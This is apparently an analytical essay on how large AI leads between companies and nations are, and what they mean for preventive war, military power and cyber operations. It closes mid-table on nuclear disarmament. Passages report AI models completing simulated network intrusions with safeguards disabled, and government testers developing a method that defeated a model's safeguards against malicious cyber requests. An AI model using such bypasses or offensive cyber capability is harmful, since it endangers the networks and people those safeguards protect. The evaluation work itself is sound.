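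A threat to destroy Moscow over access to Berlin was hard to believe, especially when Soviet troops could have answered by invading Western Europe. The blockade was also a limited challenge that Stalin could call off. The American nuclear monopoly may still have restrained him, since he didn't order his forces to shoot down the transport aircraft, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

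America's nuclear monopoly gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build its own bomb. Stalin ordered an urgent programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and spies had already passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow. Stopping the programme would have required a war, or at least a threat of war that Stalin believed.

American intelligence also expected to have more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Houghton (2013) notes that a rival's scientists and laboratories had only recently become a key part of assessing threats to national security. The United States learned of the Soviet test only afterward, from radioactive dust collected by an aircraft. This is the situation Debs and Monteiro describe, in which one side hides its work and then presents the result as an accomplished fact.

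### China's bomb, 1961–64

The United States had much better information about China, including satellite photographs of nuclear facilities under construction. President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials considered air strikes, sabotage by Taiwanese agents and joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

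Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little, because China would have only a few weapons that it could not easily deliver, and using them would invite its own destruction. He added that a strike might miss some facilities, would only delay the programme and would make the United States look like the aggressor. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

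Robert Johnson's argument fits the worked example well. The United States was so far ahead that a few Chinese bombs would barely lower its chances in a war, so it had little to gain by fighting first. But even with satellites, American analysts wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium instead of uranium. A strike on the facilities they thought most important might have left the bomb intact.

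### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make material for bombs, and that Israel, with its small territory and few cities, could not survive a nuclear attack. He also thought he had to act soon, because bombing the reactor after it began operating could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little in return.

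Israel therefore had a single visible target, a deadline, a fear of destruction and almost no risk of serious retaliation. American officials had faced several Chinese facilities and a much larger country, and they had less reason to fear for their country's survival. Both Israel and the United States were well ahead of their rivals, so differences like these are a better explanation than the size of the technological lead for why Israel attacked and the United States didn't.

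The raid stopped Iraq from using the reactor, but historians disagree about whether it kept Iraq from getting a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues from Iraqi sources that it pushed Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. That programme used a slower and more difficult method, and the 1991 Gulf War ended it before it produced a bomb. On this evidence, the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb while strengthening Iraq's wish for one and leading it to hide the work.

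In all three nuclear cases, the state considering an attack was ahead and wanted to stay there. Japan was behind in 1941, but states that are ahead may attack more often because they can expect to win. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. It argues that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

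### Can an overwhelming lead keep the peace?

The commitment problem depends on an expected change in each side's chance of winning. A side that has a 10 percent chance of winning today, and expects the same chance next year, gains nothing by attacking now. In the worked example, war would be worth 0 to that side, while peace could be worth up to 1.

Political scientists such as A. F. K. Organski and William Wohlforth have argued that this makes a very unequal balance of power safer than an equal one. The weaker side won't start a war it is bound to lose, and the stronger side can usually get what it wants without fighting. Both sides also know who would win, which removes the disagreement about relative strength that Fearon identified as another cause of war. Other states may see no point in allying against a leader they could not match even together. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar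 World* (1999) applied the argument to the United States after the Cold War.

Historical data give this view some support. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the major wars they studied broke out when the contenders were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, though only about half of such periods led to war. They had very few cases, whereas Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered many pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. It found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but that whether the two shared a border or an alliance mattered more.

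These figures may also make inequality look more peaceful than it is for weak states, because some concede without fighting. Powell's earlier work also suggests that neither equality nor inequality is safe in itself. In his model, war is least likely when each side already has roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. A lead therefore becomes dangerous when the leader's power grows much faster than its share of what is in dispute.

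Monteiro raised a more direct objection in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He calculated that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war. The United States fought much weaker states, including Iraq and Yugoslavia, and no great power was strong enough to restrain it. Wohlforth can reply that he was mainly concerned with wars between great powers, and none broke out in those decades. But nuclear weapons may explain that peace just as well as American strength does.

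An overwhelming lead also gives weaker states a reason to seek a weapon that cancels it. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, when the American lead in conventional weapons was enormous. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. North Korea was much poorer and far behind in aircraft and missiles, but its artillery helped protect it while it built a few bombs that could change the balance.

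## How large are AI gaps between companies and countries, and how long do they last?

A state has less reason to fight over a rival's lead if the lead will close in a few months. Researchers mostly measure AI gaps with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They score the follower's best model, find the last date when the leader's best model scored no higher, and count the months since then.

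### Gaps between companies

Models tend to solve nearly every problem in a typical benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. After that, the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of lead from then to June 2026, with the median model leading for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

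Some of these changes may be noise. In Epoch's figures for spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. The uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide, so the three companies were effectively level. The seven-week figure is also for individual models, and a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model.

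### Gaps between closed and open-weight models

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so outsiders can use them only through services the companies control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. They report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

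Their test is lenient. They re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

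The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyberattacks and found that they were four to seven months behind closed models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

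The newest closed models had meanwhile pulled ahead. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI models' cyber skill, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was an early test of whether they would. It beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead.

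Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. On a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American average as 76.2 percent. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is quite uncertain because it rests on that one test of 41 flaws.

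### The gap between China and the United States

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between the United States and China looks much like the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by at least four. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

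The official American estimate is similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each problem a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the problem with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities into ratings like chess ratings. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving one, DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 7 percent chance.

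Estimates from late 2026 differ on whether the gap between Chinese and American models is shrinking or growing. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed its US rivals by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, the top Chinese model scored 47 and the top American one 65, though the firm had recently changed its method. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

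### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from expressing gaps as percentages. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a second-hand summary, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the models.

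The choice of test matters even more. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a gap that disappears on some tests and is very large on others:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
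| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics problems are too easy to distinguish the two models. Public problems can also leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied that its model was only about two months behind. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, estimated a gap of eight months.

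*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

Developers' announcements need the same caution. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, claimed GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. One such result is weak evidence of a model's other cyber skills, just as Kimi K3's success in front-end coding was weak evidence of its ability to attack a network.

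A model can also have a short lag and still score far below the best model. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scores 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long GLM-5.2 took to match an older model, so it can't be used to predict how long the next nine points will take.

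All of these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Edwards and Emberson note that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Released models can be restricted too. The British and American institutes tested American models with their safeguards switched off, while the public versions refuse some of the same requests. A government that can use unrestricted or unreleased models may therefore have a larger lead than outsiders can measure, and its rivals may misjudge that lead.

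### What a lead in months is worth

Converting a lead in months into a gap in capability requires an assumption about the speed of progress. Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every four months. A lead of *L* months then multiplies the length of task by 2^(*L*/4), which is about 3.4 for seven months and 8 for twelve. If the follower's model can complete tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, the leader's can complete tasks that take about 34 hours with a seven-month lead and 80 hours with a twelve-month lead.

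If the doubling time fell to two months, a seven-month lead would equal a factor of 11. A follower that stayed 3.4 times behind would then appear only three and a half months behind. If progress is accelerating, a shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that a follower is catching up. Acceleration could explain some of the narrowing that AISI measured in cyber tasks, since AISI also saw the leading models advance rapidly over the same period.

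The practical value of the lead depends on which tasks the leader's model can do and the follower's can't. With a seven-month lead, the leader's model could carry out an attack that takes 30 hours of skilled work, while the follower's could not. Either model could carry out a five-hour attack, and the follower's might be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's runs cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI treats the lag mainly as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can get similar capabilities without safeguards.

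### How followers catch up

A follower can save much of the cost of research by letting the leader do it first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The most disputed way to follow a leading developer is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, and China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot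 unfounded.

Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation erases about half the lead that America's extra computing power would otherwise give it. ChinaTalk also draws on the institute's work, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Published research helps followers even when it omits the details, because a developer that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Chinese developers can also buy some of the same specialised training data and practice tasks that American developers bought earlier, often at a lower price.

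Hiring spreads unpublished knowledge. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian mentions two prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States: Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Hiring therefore probably spreads more ideas among American companies than from the United States to China.

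Theft could close a gap much faster. A rival that stole the trained parameters of a leading model would have that model without the months of research and training. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and it would start to fall behind again if it could not build a successor.

### What keeps a leader ahead

The main American advantage is computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The Institute for Progress estimates that this alone would give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving the American advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and doubling it would lengthen the lead by the same amount.

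The United States has used export controls to keep its best chips from China, but Chinese developers have found ways around them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Developers also rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting have reduced their access, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

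Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes less efficient chips easier to run, but Qian argues that the extra power cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips.

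Leaders can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and some companies hide their models' reasoning steps. The forecast of a nine-month lag assumes that such measures slow Chinese developers. Delaying releases may have a similar effect. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might barely change.

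### Could a lead run away?

A leader might also use AI to speed up AI research, which is the usual argument for why a lead would keep growing. Suppose one developer is seven months ahead and its models then double its pace, while its rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, so the lead has grown to 19 months. Better models might then raise the leader's pace again.

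The lead grows this way only if the rival doesn't get similar research tools. If it gets them seven months later and can use them equally well, it speeds up too and stays seven months behind. Even a constant lag could leave the rival far behind in capability if progress accelerated sharply, as Bostrom pointed out. A rival with too few chips might also be unable to run enough copies of its AI researchers to keep pace.

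The measurements from 2026 show little sign of a runaway lead. If AI had doubled one company's pace of progress but not its competitors', that company should have held the top of Epoch's index for longer and longer. Instead, the typical stay fell to seven weeks, compared with a year for GPT-4. The estimated lag of Chinese models in autumn 2026 was also close to its average since 2023. Tom's Hardware expects that lag to grow, but it attributes this to chip shortages and defences against copying, and doesn't mention AI-run research.

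This evidence is weakest for unreleased models, where a runaway lead would probably begin. A developer could use its best model for its own research for months before releasing it. Public indexes would not show its lead during that time, and if it kept releasing ordinary products, it might look level with its competitors even as the lead grew. Outsiders could detect such a lead earlier if developers reported how capable their unreleased models were and how much those models sped up research.

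## Does a lead in AI models become a lead in fighting power?

Before a better AI model can help an army fight, the army needs access to the model, software that connects it to the army's data and equipment, and contracts for the hardware around it. The army then has to agree on a doctrine (a method of fighting), train its people, and produce enough weapons to matter. Most of these steps have taken far longer than the few months that separate the leading models.

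### From a better model to a better force

| Step | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Access | GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies | 14 months from public release |
| Integration | Project Maven, Pentagon software that finds objects in aerial images | 8 months to first field use, nearly 7 years to confirmed use in a large set of air strikes |
| Procurement | First Columbia-class missile submarine | 11 years from start of construction to planned completion |
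| Doctrine | AirLand Battle, the US Army's method in 1991 | 9 years from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which prompted a rethink |
| Training | Mock battles at the National Training Center | About 10 years before the Gulf War |
| Production | Ukrainian drones | 4 years from the invasion to at least 10,000 a day |

The steps can overlap, and software is much faster to buy than a submarine, but it has its own delays. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence tasks. They mainly blame a lack of suitable computers and slow purchasing rules.

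The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armies need years to absorb AI. Differences in how long they need can outweigh a lead of a few months. If one country gets a model *L* months before its rival, its lead in military use is *L* plus the months the rival needs to absorb the model, minus the months the country itself needs. With a seven-month lead, a country that needs five years will field the model 17 months after a rival that needs three.

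This argument is strongest for the first model an army adopts. Once the army has connected its data and trained its staff, it may be able to swap in a newer model within weeks. The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. If both sides could do that, nearly all of a seven-month lead would carry over into military software, but it would not give the leading side more missiles.

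In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued that an innovation spreads slowly when each unit is expensive and when armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier in the First World War, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had done more to build their fleets around it. Copies of an AI model are cheap, so reorganisation is probably the bigger obstacle. Horowitz now expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape how people work with AI more than the technology does.

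A country with better AI models may still have a military that is slow to use them. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that US military headquarters organised on a 200-year-old Napoleonic model are too slow to work with AI agents and should become smaller. RAND (2025) found that some US Army units had little experience even with drones, partly because their leaders worried about losing or damaging the drones.

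A force that relies on AI may also lose access to it in battle, because running a model in a distant data centre adds another link that an attacker can break. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so the Pentagon cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) adds that civilians own much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure that command now depends on.

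Orders from Beijing can speed up the Chinese military's access to AI, but officers still have to learn to use it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the military's own goals for AI. The Cipher Brief's claim that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" probably overstates how easily the military could use what those companies provide.

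### What RAND expects AI to change

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI could affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. Its assessment is preliminary because few wars have yet tested these effects.

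RAND expects AI to make large numbers of cheap weapons more valuable. In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 950 cheap drones meet 300 advanced jets, each nine times as effective as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. RAND also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

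But researchers have found little sign of the square law in records of air combat. Under the linear law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and the jets win with about 194 left. The case for cheap drones is therefore less certain than the example suggests, although an army can afford to lose them.

AI will also help armies find targets by combining data from many sensors. RAND expects forces trying to hide to respond with software that plans deception by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. An earlier article in War on the Rocks called such software "fog of war machines" and suggested that these forces could add signs of fakery to their genuine signals, so that an enemy could not learn to tell real from fake.

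ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that hiding should remain possible. Combining sensor data is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. This only partly supports the argument, because an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile. The more important limit is that computers cannot analyse information that no sensor collected.

RAND expects mission command, in which senior commanders set goals and local units decide how to reach them, to survive the adoption of AI. It does not expect a single machine general or swarms that need no orders to replace it. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and faster thinking at either level does not remove that difference.

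Cyber attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. RAND thinks AI could reduce this advantage over the long term by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. But an attacker who took over the AI guarding a network would gain a great deal. The summary that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted under the report's title advises the United States not to assume that being first will give it an unassailable lead, and to expect opponents to adapt.

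### Can AI supply the skill that an army lacks?

If modern weapons are effective mainly against unskilled opponents, as Biddle argued, AI that gave those opponents basic skills could greatly reduce the value of a technological lead. At 73 Easting, even a program less capable than a frontier model could have alerted the Iraqi crews that piled sand would not protect them and raised an alarm when the scouts went silent.

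But in Biddle's simulation, correcting only one of those mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, so an AI adviser would have had to fix both. The crews would also have needed digging equipment, time, and the nerve to work in the open with bombers overhead.

Evidence from civilian work is mixed on whether AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-support workers much more than experienced ones. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, owners who were already doing well improved, while those doing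 badly did worse.

The support workers all had similar tasks, and their company had organised the work for them. The business owners had to decide for themselves which advice to follow, which is closer to an officer's position in a badly run army. Horowitz warns that people who see a technology as a silver bullet become less likely to look for its mistakes. A poorly trained staff may be least able to notice bad advice.

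AI may also weaken skills that an army already has. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the US Air Force plan for the possibility that analysts will lose skills as they come to rely on AI. Software does not create the familiarity that RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) describes in the best small units, where soldiers can recognise one another in the dark by their walk, and in the best staffs, which learn their commander's needs over time.

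AI will probably help weak forces most with tasks that one person can do at a screen, such as reading images, translating intercepted messages or planning a route. It will probably widen the gap between weak and strong forces where many units must act together, because this requires shared training and officers whom their government trusts to make decisions. No war has yet tested this properly. According to LB.ua's *Як аналітики RAND бачать можливу війну між НАТО і РФ* (2025), RAND analysts concluded from the war in Ukraine that competence matters at least as much as technology.

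### Cyber operations as the quickest route

AI can change cyber operations sooner than other kinds of fighting, because a model can do much of the work itself on existing computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have not had strategic effects mainly because of a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to relieve.

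The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, is one measure of models' progress. A model must move through a company network, from first reconnaissance to the theft of protected data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The network is small and weakly defended, and AISI planted a route through it.

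In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos, which also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that includes an industrial control system. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation, Zero Energy.

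| Simulation | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in later results |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
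| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to chance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy network had several layers of modern protection and no planted route, and that the models received only a goal. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

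AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test and left out several things a real attacker would face. Automated protection ran on the network, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One important Windows defence was off, and there were no cloud services or real users. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials.

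Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Breaking into a network is also only the first step in a military operation. In 2022, for example, Russia failed to exploit the hacking of Ukraine's satellite modems before Ukraine's defences recovered.

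### The defenders' head start

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it publicly, which gave them time to repair their software. The benefit depends on how fast they work. If a similar model reaches attackers after 30 days and an organisation needs 60 to repair its software, attackers have a month to exploit the remaining flaws.

Other companies can shorten the head start without stealing anything. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 came close to the first version of Mythos on The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 was already available to the public. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tested. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version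 worked.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic's partners kept some advantage because they also received the newer version of Mythos. Organisations without access gain less. A hospital or a small state, for example, benefits when its software suppliers publish fixes, but it can't use the model to examine systems it built itself.

### What AI did in the wars of 2025 and 2026

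In its annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, wrote that AI had already influenced targeting and streamlined decision-making in recent conflicts. In The Cipher Brief's account of the assessment, the office did not specify which systems mattered or how much they mattered.

Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which the think tank CNAS republished, says the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble plans for strikes. It also says militaries have used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says Maven was used in targeting decisions in the Iran war.

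The number of targets does not show how much AI contributed. Coalition aircraft made more than 40,000 strikes in about six weeks in 1991 without AI targeting tools, though strikes and targets are different units. A fair test would compare how long planners took and how many mistakes they made with and without AI. Iran was also still firing missiles months after the war began, despite the faster targeting.

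*The Data Is the Target* repeats a less certain report that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If true, it would support the idea that AI can give a weaker side some of the skill it lacks, though the models may not have found anything that Iranian analysts would have missed. The article also describes an American error in which an AI system led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it.

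### Who controls a company's lead?

Private companies own the leading American models, so the US military cannot simply use them as it likes. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of mass domestic surveillance and of weapons that choose on their own whom to kill.

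Talks failed after Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on both uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a measure it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic could withhold what the government wanted, but the government could punish the company and use other suppliers.

A company's bargaining power depends largely on how far ahead it is of the next supplier. When the top model changes every few weeks, the Pentagon can replace one company with another and lose little capability. A company with a lead of several years would be much harder to replace. But it would still need electricity, chips and offices in some country, and that country's government could use laws, courts and police against it.

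Chinese companies probably have less room to refuse. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent are under significant government oversight and legal obligations.

A government can also benefit from its companies' lead without using their models in war. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington could have useful talks with Beijing about AI "because we are in the lead". Chinese officials may not have seen it that way, but the lead had become part of American diplomacy even while the Pentagon was in dispute with one of the companies that created it.

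## Could a large AI lead disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A nuclear-armed state can lose nearly all its weapons and still destroy several cities with the rest. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon within minutes, then block or shoot down whatever was left. Strategists call a complete success a splendid first strike. No government has attempted one against a nuclear-armed rival. Some writers argue that a large lead in AI could make it feasible, while others expect nuclear deterrence to survive even superintelligence.

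### What the attacker would have to destroy

The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons across silos, submarines, aircraft and, in Russia and China, trucks that carry missiles along roads. No single method of attack works against all of them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker must achieve at the same time. Five of them are technical:

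| Target | What the attacker must do | What protects it today | How AI might help the attacker |
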